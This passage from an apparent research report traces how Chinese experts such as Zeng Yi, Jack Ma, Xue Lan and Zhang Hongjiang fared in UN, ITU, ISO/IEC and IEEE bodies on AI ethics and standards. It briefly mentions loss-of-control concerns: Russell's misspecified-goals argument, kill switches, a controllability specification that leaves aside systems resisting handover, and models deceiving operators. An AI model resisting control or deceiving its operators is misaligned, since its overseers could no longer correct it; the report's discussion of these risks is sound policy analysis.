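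The expert group continued, and its next major subject was closer to frontier AI. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) deals with large multimodal models, which WHO notes are also called general-purpose foundation models. They can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce several kinds of output. The acknowledgements list the same 21 names as in 2021, so Zeng was still the only member from China. The experts met every two weeks for about four months and applied their six principles to the new models.

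Most of the risks they listed extended the earlier ethics agenda: false or incomplete answers, biased data, doctors who rely too much on the software, cyberattacks and the dominance of large technology companies. They also warned that such models might eventually weaken "human epistemic authority", meaning people's standing as a source of knowledge. This concern is broader than faulty diagnosis, but it still falls short of loss of control over AI.

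The continuing group helped Zeng because he did not need a new invitation when the technology changed. WHO had chosen him in 2019 to think about AI in hospitals, and by about 2023 he was advising on general-purpose models as a member of the same group, just as governments were starting to meet about the dangers of those models. Someone choosing members for the UN Advisory Body that year could reasonably have seen him as a current adviser to the UN system rather than a former one, though it is unknown whether anyone did. A speaker's biography for the World Health Forum at Tsinghua University lists his WHO and Advisory Body memberships without connecting them.

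### Jack Ma and the digital cooperation panel

Guterres announced the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation on 12 July 2018. He appointed 20 members, with Ma, then executive chairman of Alibaba, and Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation as co-chairs. The panel was to identify gaps in policy, research and information and propose ways to strengthen international cooperation "in the digital space", according to the UN press release reprinted in Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (2018). Other members included four government ministers, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the French economist Jean Tirole. All members served in a personal capacity, and Ma was the only one from China.

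AI was a small part of this remit. A fact sheet distributed by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, listed the panel's priority areas as inclusive development, participation in the digital economy, data, human rights, and trust and security. AI was not a priority area itself, though it could come up under several of them.

The panel presented its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. By then its members and staff had consulted more than 4,000 people from 104 states and visited technology centres in China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley. On AI, the panel asked designers of "autonomous intelligent systems" to make the systems' decisions explainable and to keep people accountable for their use, according to the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*. This was sensible but hardly new, since the G20's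 ministers had endorsed transparency and accountability in AI the day before.

Ma was very visible throughout. For the launch, he took part in a live webchat with Guterres and Gates, which UN media and the Chinese state agency Xinhua covered. He talked mostly about commerce. According to UN News' *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report* (2019), he said that half of the most effective sellers on Alibaba's platforms were women, and blamed most fears about the internet on developed economies that wanted to "hold on to yesterday". In the UN's press release, he called for technology that would include small businesses, rural people and developing countries.

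Ma came closest to discussing AI when he talked about schools. At the panel's first in-person meeting, in September 2018, he said he wanted children to learn "to do things chips and robots cannot do", according to *Jack Ma Calls for Digital Cooperation and SDG Progress at UN Week* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site. None of these remarks would have made him an authority on AI governance, and he probably did not intend them to.

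### Why Ma had no later role

The panel's work ended with its report, so Ma had no continuing seat. But Guterres used the recommendations. In the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, issued in June 2020, he included global cooperation on AI among eight areas for action and planned a new advisory body on the subject. Its members were to come from governments, UN bodies, companies, universities and civil society, according to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, so the plan left room for business figures. When Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023, Zeng was on it and Ma was not. There is also no sign that Ma took part in the other official talks on AI risk.

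Politics is an obvious explanation. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators for putting risk control ahead of innovation. They then halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, his payments company, and his influence declined, according to the encyclopaedia article *Ma Yun*. He largely withdrew from public life. A foreign organiser who invited him after that would have been choosing someone out of favour in Beijing, and Ma had good reason to decline.

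But organisers of talks on frontier AI risk might well have passed him over even if he had stayed on good terms with Beijing. He had stepped down as Alibaba's chairman in September 2019, three months after the panel reported and more than a year before the dispute with the regulators. In a debate with Elon Musk in Shanghai that August, he had also dismissed the idea that machines might come to control people.

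Ma's later return to public view supports this reading to some extent. In June 2026 he planted rice near Hangzhou with senior managers from Alibaba and Ant Group, which DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026) called a rare public appearance. On 26 November he visited engineers at T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *“平头哥”关键时刻，马云现身* (Chen, 2026). He can evidently appear in public again and take an interest in AI. But it was Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who presented the company's AI plans at a Paris technology conference that June, according to *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026). Admittedly, encouraging engineers at home is much safer for Ma than speaking about AI policy abroad, so politics may still be holding him back.

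### Specialists, celebrities and staff

Ma, like Zeng, held several seats, so the number of seats does not explain why Zeng did better. The OECD's late-2019 biography, *Jack Ma*, describes him as a UN advocate for the Sustainable Development Goals, a trustee of the World Economic Forum, a board member of The Nature Conservancy and co-chair of Guterres's panel. These posts covered development, business and conservation, and he owed them largely to his fame and his company. Zeng's seats at WHO and UNESCO both concerned AI ethics, on which he had published before either appointment. Each new seat therefore strengthened the case for choosing him when somebody next wanted a Chinese expert on that subject.

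That process can involve very little fresh judgement. The heads of WHO, UNESCO and the UN each appointed Zeng to serve in a personal capacity, but these appointments are weaker evidence of his standing abroad than they appear, because the three bodies belonged to one system and all wanted regional balance, and a UNESCO official had observed the WHO group. Choosing a Chinese scientist whom another agency had already appointed was convenient and carried little risk. Zeng may have gained some of his authority from having served on earlier bodies, regardless of what he contributed in the meetings.

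The comparison also can't separate the effects of expertise from those of politics, because Zeng kept the Chinese state's confidence and Ma lost it. If Zeng had attacked his regulators in 2020, as Ma did, he might have lost his UN career despite his publications.

Ma is better compared with Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who was one of the two executive directors of the panel's small secretariat. Few people outside the UN would have known Gill's name in 2019, and he had no company behind him, but Guterres made him envoy on technology in 2022 and he went on to help run the UN's work on AI. Unlike Ma, he stayed with the subject after the panel closed.

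## The ITU's AI for Good summits, 2017–2022

In May 2018, Gill and David Li, who ran an innovation lab in Shenzhen, spoke in the same session at the second AI for Good summit in Geneva. Gill joined the secretariat of Guterres's panel two months later. At the first summit, in June 2017, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhang Hongjiang of ByteDance, a Chinese internet company, had appeared on the same programme as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. All four later took part in the scientists' dialogues on frontier AI risk that began in 2023. If the Geneva meetings led to those dialogues, AI for Good would be a good example of early work on AI ethics carrying over into later diplomacy on frontier risk.

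### A meeting for talks and projects

The ITU organised the 2017 summit in partnership with twenty UN agencies and with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions, as co-organiser. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), more than 500 people attended from governments, companies, universities, UN agencies and civil society. They discussed how AI could advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger and improving health. After a first day of talks and panels, participants spent two days in sixteen "breakthrough groups", which were supposed to produce practical proposals.

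Nobody at the summit negotiated or voted on a text. According to the programme in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), the organisers planned only to "propose strategies" in the closing session. Some speakers had more ambitious ideas. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation office, thought there might eventually be a "Convention on AI", and the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The summit could publicise these ideas but had no power to carry them out. ITU also issues technical standards, but its members write them in separate committees.

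### Zhao Houlin and the dispute over Chinese heads of UN agencies

The summits began while Zhao Houlin was ITU's Secretary-General. Zhao, a Chinese engineer, had joined ITU's staff in 1986 after working for China's telecommunications ministry. ITU's member states elected him Secretary-General in 2014, and he served from January 2015 to the end of 2022. He spoke at the opening and close of the 2017 summit and signed the foreword to its report with the head of XPRIZE.

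Zhao took part as ITU Secretary-General, an international civil servant, rather than as a Chinese expert. ITU's constitution forbids its elected officials to seek or accept instructions from any government. His recorded remarks were typical of a host, such as his statement that AI gave innovators tools to help solve the world's greatest challenges. Margaret Chan of Hong Kong, whom Beijing had nominated to lead WHO, also spoke as the head of an agency. She doubted that a machine could act with compassion and asked whether a patient could sue it for malpractice. Neither appearance is much evidence of the standing of China's AI specialists.

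Critics, especially in the United States, doubted that Chinese heads of UN agencies were neutral. By late 2019 Chinese nationals led four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies: the ITU and the agencies for food and agriculture, civil aviation and industrial development. American officials argued that China used such posts to promote its own policies and companies. They could cite Zhao's defence of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In April 2019, when the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, he said that the American concerns seemed to rest on politics and trade rather than evidence. Critics could also cite Wu Hongbo, a former UN under-secretary-general, who told a Chinese television audience in 2018 that he would defend his country's interests where its sovereignty and security were at stake.

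Zhao answered that Huawei should have an equal chance to bid for contracts, and that anyone who found wrongdoing could then bring charges. Several European governments were also still unwilling to ban Huawei at the time. Huawei and its Western competitors all belonged to ITU's technical sectors, so a Secretary-General from another country might have been cautious too. Wu had worked in a different part of the UN, and his remark is not evidence of what Zhao did. In 2018 the member states re-elected Zhao with 176 of 178 votes. Many governments that distrusted Beijing must have voted for him, although he had no opponent.

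The dispute matters here because Zhao could have used AI for Good to promote Chinese experts. The 2017 line-up gives little sign that he did. ITU listed about 120 speakers, and only Xue and Zhang came from institutions in China. India had at least three. The programme committee included Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and several UN agencies, but nobody from China. Its chairman, Amir Banifatemi, came from XPRIZE.

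### How Chinese participants were recruited

The best account of the recruitment is *来自于ITU秘书长赵厚麟先生的感谢信* (2017), a Chinese article reposted on Tencent Cloud about a thank-you letter from Zhao. According to the article, both ITU and China's industry ministry asked Xu Guibao, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, to help organise Chinese experts from companies, universities and research institutes to attend the summit. Several experts went as a result, though the article does not name them.

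It would be natural for ITU to ask a member state's ministry to help find people, and the request need not have come from Zhao himself. In his letter to Xu, dated 16 June 2017, Zhao thanked him for his "support towards" the summit and for his "expertise and unique perspective as a speaker from Academia", but did not mention recruitment, so the letter doesn't settle the matter. The wording is so general that many other speakers may have received the same letter.

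If the article is right, an invitation to Geneva is weaker evidence of an expert's standing than it seems. The organisers did not need governments to nominate experts, but they apparently went through a ministry to reach those in China. An expert whom Xu brought may have been invited because of contacts in Beijing rather than a reputation abroad. It is unclear whether Xu brought Xue and Zhang. Both had studied and worked abroad, and Xue had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, where Veloso taught, so the programme committee could easily have known of them without Xu's help.

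More Chinese participants sat in the audience than spoke on stage. ITU's list of participating organisations included China's science ministry, its diplomatic mission in Geneva and FiberHome, a telecoms equipment maker. A month later, the State Council published the plan that committed China to an active part in the global governance of AI. The officials who went to Geneva may have wanted to see what such governance could look like, or may just have been curious about a new event.

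### What the Chinese speakers argued

Russell and Xue both took part in a plenary called "Future Roadmap – Collaborating for Good" on the afternoon of 7 June. Russell was one of five opening speakers, and Xue sat on the panel that followed, with officials from ITU, UNICEF and the UN human rights office, among others. The AI news site Synced published a photograph from the session in its report on the summit and named them both in the caption.

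Russell compared people who give instructions to intelligent machines with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. He argued that machines would become very good at pursuing the purposes people gave them, and that people have a long history of specifying purposes badly. This is one of the main arguments for taking loss of control seriously. Xue was instead concerned with institutions. According to IP-Watch (2017), he observed that ITU and many other organisations were already working on AI, and asked how the different regimes they were developing would fit together.

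According to Synced, Xue saw three difficulties for governments. He called one a "regime complex", a term that scholars of international relations use for overlapping institutions with none clearly in charge. Synced took it to mean that AI was hard for several levels of government to manage, but the other two accounts of his remarks fit the scholarly meaning better. He also thought that AI was developing faster than governments could make rules for it, and that countries would struggle to agree on ethical values. He advised being adaptable and accepting some ambiguity.

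Xue's most specific proposal was a "global knowledge alliance", which would at least give everyone "a clear sense of where the technology is". The international scientific reports on AI that governments commissioned after 2023 serve a similar purpose, but nothing connects them with his remark. Others at the summit also wanted to pool knowledge. Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee, for example, called for a non-profit agency of experts to advise developing countries. In the surviving accounts of the session, Xue did not address Russell's point about machines with the wrong purpose.

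Zhang spoke the next morning in a group on privacy and security. He suggested bringing together governments, international bodies and privacy institutions to examine whether existing rules could still protect personal data. It is unclear how much of this was his own idea, because the organisers had asked almost the same question, in very similar words, in their advance description of the session. Zhang may have followed that description closely, or whoever summarised his talk may have borrowed from it. The group then recommended model laws on privacy and security that countries could adopt independently.

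Xu's talk on the last afternoon went badly. The moderator, Lynne Parker, introduced a senior engineer from his academy and said that the summit had heard about China's large investments in AI but had not "really heard too much from them". The captions in ITU's *Approaches by Governments, Industries, and Other Stakeholders* (2017) do not name the speaker, but the programme listed Xu in that session. The microphone was so muffled that the captioner caught only fragments about a government action plan, standardisation and collaboration. Parker then explained that there was no interpretation and that the speaker was not comfortable answering questions, and suggested that people look for him afterwards.

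The anonymous article that Tencent Cloud reposted is much more positive. According to it, Chinese experts were active at the summit and international colleagues widely recognised their expertise. That could be true of Xue or of informal conversations, but it is hard to believe of Xu's talk. In its official report, ITU summarised the remarks of seven other people in his session but did not mention him or China's policies, and it left him off the list of speakers.

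A few participants discussed keeping control of AI. Besides Russell's warning, the ethics group considered how to monitor a system's activity and when to use a "kill switch". Nobody from a Chinese institution is on record as contributing to either discussion. The Chinese speakers dealt with governance, data protection and national policy, the usual subjects of the ethics agenda.

### The careers of Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang

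Foreign universities and research institutes had known Xue for years before he went to Geneva as someone who could explain Chinese policy in fluent English. After his doctorate in engineering and public policy, he taught at George Washington University, and he returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. There he became known for his work on science policy and, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, on crisis management. By 2017 he was dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management.

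Most of his career in AI governance came later. In 2018 he became dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's programme for graduate students from around the world. In 2019 the science ministry made him chair of its expert committee on AI governance, and in 2020 he became head of Tsinghua's new Institute for AI International Governance. These were Chinese appointments, and an hour or two on a panel in Geneva probably had little to do with them. They also gave foreigners far stronger reasons to seek him out than the summit had. But he was speaking about the international governance of AI in Geneva two years before he led the committee, so his interest in the subject did not begin with a government post.

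Zhang came from industry and had a more technical background. He earned his doctorate in Denmark, worked in Singapore and for Hewlett-Packard in California, and in the late 1990s helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. From 2011 to 2016 he was chief executive of the Chinese software company Kingsoft. He went to Geneva as head of a ByteDance research centre on technical strategy, when few people outside China had heard of the company.

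In 2018 Zhang became chairman of the new Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which released the Beijing AI Principles the next year. The academy holds an annual conference where well-known foreign researchers speak to a Chinese audience. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the values adjusted in training), about ten times as many as GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. The US National Academy of Engineering elected Zhang a member in 2022. His 2017 talk on privacy would have added very little to his standing with organisers of meetings on the most capable AI systems, who could see him as the head of an institution that built large models and already had contacts with foreign scientists.

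### The later summits

The 2018 summit again had few speakers from China. Its speaker page (ITU, 2018) has more than 130 entries, which include at least three people from China apart from Zhao: Liu Zhe, a professor at Peking University; David Li of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab; and Liu Yang, the first Chinese woman in space. The page omits many names, so there may have been others. Even with two or three more, Chinese speakers would have made up less than five per cent of the total, although China was already one of the two leading powers in AI.

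None of the three held a post like Xue's or Zhang's. Liu Yang attended as an astronaut, and the organisers also invited Italy's first woman in space. Li's session, on 17 May, was about investment. In ITU's *Collaborating and Investing in Beneficial AI* (2018), the moderator introduces him after a Saudi deputy minister and Gill, then India's representative at the Conference on Disarmament. The minister described his government's spending on AI and a planned "intelligent city". Gill presented the work of an Indian task force on AI and the economy, and argued that dividing AI into good and bad was too simple, since any technology can serve several purposes.

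The ITU held another summit in Geneva in May 2019. During the pandemic it moved AI for Good online and ran events throughout the year, and the summit did not return to Geneva until 2023. Online talks could reach more people, but speakers no longer spent three days in the same building as the other guests. If the main benefit of the early summits was meeting people, Chinese experts who joined the online events between 2020 and 2022 probably gained less.

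ITU did not list Zeng Yi among its 2017 speakers, and it is unclear whether he spoke at a later summit. Either way, his publications and the Beijing AI Principles explain his appointments by WHO and UNESCO better than a summit talk would.

### What a speaking slot was worth

Speakers gained some visibility, a line for a biography and the chance to meet people, but they had no share in writing anything that governments would later use. Members of UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group helped to draft the Recommendation, whereas Xue's proposal got a sentence in ITU's report. Visibility also varied, since the press noticed Xue but almost nobody could hear Xu.

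Some participants got more out of the summits by taking on work afterwards. Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer who spoke in both 2017 and 2018, later chaired the focus group on AI for health that ITU ran with WHO. None of the Chinese speakers from those two years appears to have led a comparable project for ITU. Language may have been an obstacle for Xu, while Xue and Zhang had no such difficulty but were probably too busy in Beijing.

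Li's case is weak evidence that contact alone was not enough to secure an appointment. He had shared a session with Gill, who was the UN's technology envoy by the time Guterres appointed the UN Advisory Body in 2023, but Li was not appointed. Nor were Xue, Zhang, Xu or Liu Zhe. At least two other speakers did join the body. Virginia Dignum, who had been in Zhang's session on privacy, was a prominent scholar of AI ethics, and Omar Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, so AI for Good is not needed to explain their appointments either.

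The later connection between Xue, Zhang, Russell and Bengio is more suggestive, because all four attended the 2017 summit, six years before the dialogues on AI risk began. Xue and Russell almost certainly spoke to each other there, but none of the four is known to have traced their later cooperation to Geneva. Bengio and Zhang spoke in different sessions and may not have met among the more than 500 people at the summit. AI specialists could also meet at many other conferences, including those of Zhang's own academy.

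The four could hardly have built a relationship around frontier AI risk in 2017, because only Russell is on record as raising anything like it at the summit. Bengio told the audience that AI was still "very, very far" from human level and spent much of his time on how it could serve health and development. The dangers of advanced AI became a main concern for him only in 2023, after systems such as ChatGPT changed his view of how soon they might arrive.

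## Technical standards committees: ISO/IEC, ITU-T and IEEE

Unlike the speakers at AI for Good, engineers on standards committees spent years drafting texts that companies and regulators might rely on, but few outsiders knew their names. China sent many more people to these committees than to the UN's ethics groups. If long service in an international body were enough to bring someone into the diplomacy on frontier AI risk, some of these Chinese members should have taken part in it.

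### How a standard is made

SC 42 belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in which a single national body represents each country. China's is the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, and the American one is ANSI, a private non-profit. A member proposes a project, the others vote on whether to take it up, and enough of them must promise to supply experts. A working group then writes the text. Its convenor runs the meetings, and a project editor keeps the draft and suggests how to settle comments. National bodies comment and vote at several stages. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

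Developing a standard takes years. In April 2019, SC 42's members set a timetable for a standard on how organisations should govern their use of AI, according to a history of SC 42 by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). They planned a committee draft for April 2020, a draft standard for November 2020 and publication in November 2021. They published it in 2022. SC 42 also issues technical reports, which are informational, and technical specifications, for subjects not ready for a full standard.

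National bodies appoint the experts in a working group, and many are company engineers, but under ISO's rules they formally act in a personal capacity, as UNESCO's 24 experts did. A government agency appoints China's experts, so ordinary membership of a working group is very weak evidence of a reputation abroad. A post as convenor or editor is better evidence, because the other countries on the committee have to accept the person.

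### Who chaired SC 42

JTC 1 created SC 42 in October 2017, at a meeting in Vladivostok, and appointed Wael William Diab as chair. Diab was then a senior director at Huawei, according to *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018). People familiar with the process told Ding and his co-authors that countries had fought hard over the secretariat, which does much to guide a committee's work. ANSI won the secretariat, and Ding and his co-authors presented the choice of Diab as chair and Beijing as host of the first meeting as a kind of consolation for China.

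But Diab did not represent China. A January 2019 presentation (Diab, 2019) lists him as the chair from the United States, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists him under ANSI, so Americans formally held both top posts. The two descriptions are compatible, since a national body can put forward someone who works in its country for a foreign company. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study of China's role in standards that the US standards institute, NIST, commissioned on the instructions of Congress, reports that ITU uses a similar rule and counts Futurewei, Huawei's US subsidiary, as American.

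Diab's appointment may reflect Huawei's recruitment more than China's influence. Pollock and Taylor's *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies* cites research which found that people affiliated with Huawei were more likely than other Chinese participants to get leadership posts. The researchers attributed this partly to Huawei hiring people with long experience of standards work. Diab has outlasted the controversy, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027.

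### The Beijing meeting and the white paper

SC 42 first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, organised a large Chinese delegation led by its vice president, Sun Wenlong. The delegates came from companies such as Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, from universities, and from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi works. Ding and colleagues don't name Zeng among the delegates.

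Sun's delegation presented a white paper on AI standardisation that CESI had put together that January with more than 30 companies, universities and institutes. The contributors included the Chinese branches of IBM, Intel and Panasonic, but no major civil society group. They listed 23 standards as urgent, for reasons that included better products, easier exchange of data and a stronger position in foreign markets. Companies can also earn royalties when a standard requires technology they have patented.

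The white paper also has a chapter on safety, ethics and privacy, which DigiChina translated. It says that an AI system, once started, needs no further instructions from a controller, and that the system's decisions might have unforeseen consequences. It concludes that designers should make the system's goals "consistent with the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans". This is close to the argument Stuart Russell had made in Geneva about machines with the wrong purpose, but the white paper does not develop it and turns to legal liability, biased university admissions and consent to the use of personal data. It calls for China to promote universal principles and standards for AI safety through international cooperation.

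The most important decision in Beijing was about ethics. SC 42's members asked ISO's management to lift its exclusion of "societal concerns" from the committee's work. Ding and colleagues thought that this wider remit and China's strong start could let Chinese participants influence ethical and social norms as well as technical specifications. Chinese media also described the meeting as a gain in the country's "right to speak", usually translated as "discourse power".

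### The posts that Chinese experts held

Liu Tangli of China's CESI convened SC 42's study group on computational approaches to AI. (Ding and colleagues call her "Liu Yuli", probably by mistake.) When SC 42 made the group a permanent working group in April 2019, Liu stayed on as convenor, with Sun Ning as secretary. Sun took over as convenor in 2022. Zhang Qun had been the study group's secretary and later held the same post in the working group on use cases. Sun and Zhang probably worked for CESI too, since, according to Xu's *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023*, it runs the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42.

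The ethical subjects went to another working group, on trustworthiness, with an Irish convenor. Its first editors all came from Europe or the United States:

| Subject | Editor | National body |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical and societal concerns | Mikael Hjalmarson | Sweden |
| Overview of trustworthiness | Orit Levin | United States |
| Bias | Jutta Williams, then Adam Leon Smith | United States, then UK |
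| Robustness of neural networks | Arnault Ioualalen | France |
| Risk management | Peter Deussen | Germany |

The first AI report that China led in SC 42 was a survey of computational methods, edited by Ma Wanzhong. iFlytek proposed it, so Ma presumably worked there. SC 42 approved the project in 2019 and published the report in December 2021. It was useful background for engineers but would have been of little use to diplomats.

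One later project was closer to frontier AI risk. In spring 2021 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to ballot its members on a document about the "controllability" of automated AI systems, and a Chinese expert edited it. In slides from 2024, SC 42 congratulated the editor by first name only, as "Xiaoqui". The finished technical specification deals with how an operator can observe a system's state and take back control, and what can go wrong during the handover. Few ethics texts of the period covered these questions. But the drafters had in mind systems that hand over control when asked, such as a self-driving car returning the wheel to its driver, and did not try to specify what to do about a system that resists.

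### Facial recognition at ITU-T

ITU's standardisation sector, ITU-T, is more open to companies. Governments are its full members, but firms and universities can join for a fee and submit "contributions" to its study groups, which write voluntary standards called Recommendations. In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Two months earlier, the United States had put Dahua, which makes surveillance cameras, on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

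ITU had already approved at least one related standard, in June 2019, for "smart" street lights, which can carry video-monitoring equipment. The facial-recognition drafts are harder to trace, because ITU removes the names of editors and supporting companies when it publishes a Recommendation. They had a good chance of approval, though. Exovera counted 2,766 items on ITU-T's work programme between 2017 and 2022 and found only two that ITU had formally refused to approve, although members dropped or postponed others. ITU-T also has a team for AI in multimedia, which would probably handle software that analyses video. Chinese members proposed every AI item on the team's list, and both of its leaders were Chinese.

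Critics worried most about countries that import the technology. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a company that writes a standard can win customers there as well as tailor the text to its products. Human rights campaigners also complained that hardly any experts on privacy or consumer protection attended ITU's meetings. Michael Kratsios of the White House took up the issue the following year.

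ITU's defenders can reply that its standards are voluntary and do not authorise police to do anything that national law forbids. Western companies were also free to submit rival proposals. Pollock and Taylor, who do not admire China's approach, think Chinese representatives gained influence partly because Western firms had cut their spending on standards work after the 2008 financial crisis. These points do not address the complaint about missing expertise, since privacy campaigners can rarely pay for years of meetings in Geneva.

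The affair made the companies better known, but not the engineers who had written the proposals. Even if journalists had named them, a reputation for drafting surveillance standards would hardly have helped them get invited to later talks on AI safety.

### The IEEE's ethics initiative

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States, started a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in 2016. Its volunteers wrote a long guide called *Ethically Aligned Design*. By the second draft, in December 2017, the initiative had grown from about 100 people to more than 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. They joined as individuals and did not need a government's nomination.

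The volunteers included a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, a subject that UNESCO's experts later dropped from their draft. A Chinese scholar who worked on that chapter would have had a relevant qualification for the talks of 2023. But no Chinese scholar is closely associated with the initiative, and being one of 250 volunteers is weak evidence of standing. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considers the IEEE not truly international because so many of its participants come from the United States.

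According to Xu, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry institute that sent Xu Guibao to Geneva in 2017, has been working to get its own AI standards adopted as IEEE and ITU-T standards.

### Do numbers equal influence?

Exovera's study has the most detailed figures on China's presence. The company belongs to an American defence contractor and might be expected to stress the threat, so its more cautious findings are fairly persuasive.

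| Exovera's measure | China, 2012 | China, latest | United States, 2012 | United States, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of ITU | 16 | 106 (2022) | 114 | 118 (2022) |
| Share of contributions to ITU-T study groups | 29% | 53% (2021) | roughly 10% | roughly 10% (2021) |
| Secretariats of ISO committees | 51 | 76 (2022) | 119 | 92 (2022) |
| Convenors of ISO working groups | 75 | 226 (2021) | 534 | 421 (2021) |

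China's presence grew steeply in both ISO and ITU. At ISO it still held fewer posts than the United States, but at ITU it was already submitting more contributions than the United States in 2012 and had almost as many members by 2022. Chinese experts helped lead 56 of the 81 topics that ITU-T studied between 2017 and 2021, but China held only two of the eleven study-group chairs, the same number as Japan and South Korea. Exovera concluded that China gained many posts where their number was unlimited and did about as well as other active countries where it had to compete for them.

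Part of the increase comes from incentives within China. The standards agency asks its committees to report how many international posts they hold, how many standards they have led and how many meetings they have attended. Local governments also offer money. In 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan to an organisation that helped write an international standard. Paying per document leads people to write more of them, and some may split one proposal into several. Foreign participants told researchers that many Chinese submissions were poor and solved no real problem. Long-serving ITU delegates also told Pollock and Taylor that Chinese members sent working groups large numbers of papers shortly before meetings, and that some got through because there were so many.

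Even a weak proposal becomes a standard if it passes, so this last complaint does not rule out influence. Exovera also found that Chinese experts had often written the documents that shape later work, such as vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures (descriptions of a system's parts and how they fit together). Huawei, for instance, led ISO and IEC's standard on the vocabulary of big data, and defining terms brings some influence over everyone who uses them.

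Numbers did not help much when other countries organised against a proposal. In 2019 Huawei and its partners proposed a redesigned internet, "New IP", to the ITU. Critics feared it would make surveillance and central control easier. The United States and others objected, and in December 2020 the responsible study group refused to work on it. Some standards specialists told researchers that standing as a trusted voice on a committee matters more than votes or paperwork.

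China's position in ISO's AI work was modest. In 2022, five of the 32 SC 42 projects in progress had a Chinese editor, and one of those had an American co-editor. Experts from Germany and the UK edited the two basic texts, on AI terminology and on machine learning. Exovera called AI at ISO "not an area where China is particularly influential". China's single vote also counted for less as SC 42 grew from 22 participating members in January 2019 to 39 by 2024.

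### Who reappeared after 2023

None of the Chinese officers and editors named here is known to have joined the official talks on frontier AI risk. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation in Beijing that grew out of China's annual internet conference, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report that Zeng Yi had co-led. The report names dozens of contributors, most of them from Chinese companies, universities and institutes. Liu Tangli, Sun Ning, Zhang Qun, Ma Wanzhong and Sun Wenlong are not among them, though one might expect them to be. The contributors do include staff of Huawei and ZTE and an expert from the British Standards Institution, so the organisers were not excluding people who work on standards.

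Wei Kai, director of CAICT's AI institute, comes closest to being an exception. He contributed to the report and, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), co-leads the conference's programme on AI standards and chaired its meeting on standards for responsible AI in May 2026. But he was not an SC 42 officer, and his job at CAICT is enough to explain both roles. Contributing to a report for a Chinese organisation is also different from negotiating with foreign governments.

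Ma's later record is more typical of the group. He presented a document on data quality at a workshop on AI standards, according to the programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*.

One explanation for the small overlap, which Fort argues for, is that the members of SC 42 mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI, at least compared with the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. This is truer of the national bodies, which deal with every kind of standard, than of the individuals they send. An engineer from iFlytek, for example, presumably knew a good deal about machine learning. But the explanation fits Liu, who had been secretary of a study group on smart cities before she led one on AI. Her skill was in running standards groups, which transferred easily from one technology to another but was not much use for working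 out whether a model could deceive its operators.

These engineers also faced obstacles unrelated to their knowledge. ISO and ITU publish standards without their authors' names, so a diplomat impressed by a document might not know whom to invite. Employers paid the engineers to look after a product or a national position, and had little to gain from lending them to talks about catastrophic risk. The United States put iFlytek on the same blacklist as Dahua in October 2019, which made its staff awkward for Western organisers to invite. The engineers may also not have wanted to go, because a summit on AI safety doesn't offer the committee posts or finished documents that China rewards in standards work.

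### Standards and frontier safety in 2025 and 2026

Standards bodies have moved closer to frontier AI, though their people have mostly stayed out of the diplomacy. Governments that agree on safety testing still need common methods, and a voluntary standard becomes binding if a law refers to it. In 2024 Fort found that SC 42 had concentrated on terminology and general guidance and had done little work specific to frontier safety. ISO and IEC usually revise a standard only every five years, a long time in AI. She suggested that the safety institutes could advise their national standards bodies, write standards among themselves, or negotiate some directly with China. She named CAICT as one of the closest Chinese equivalents to a safety institute.

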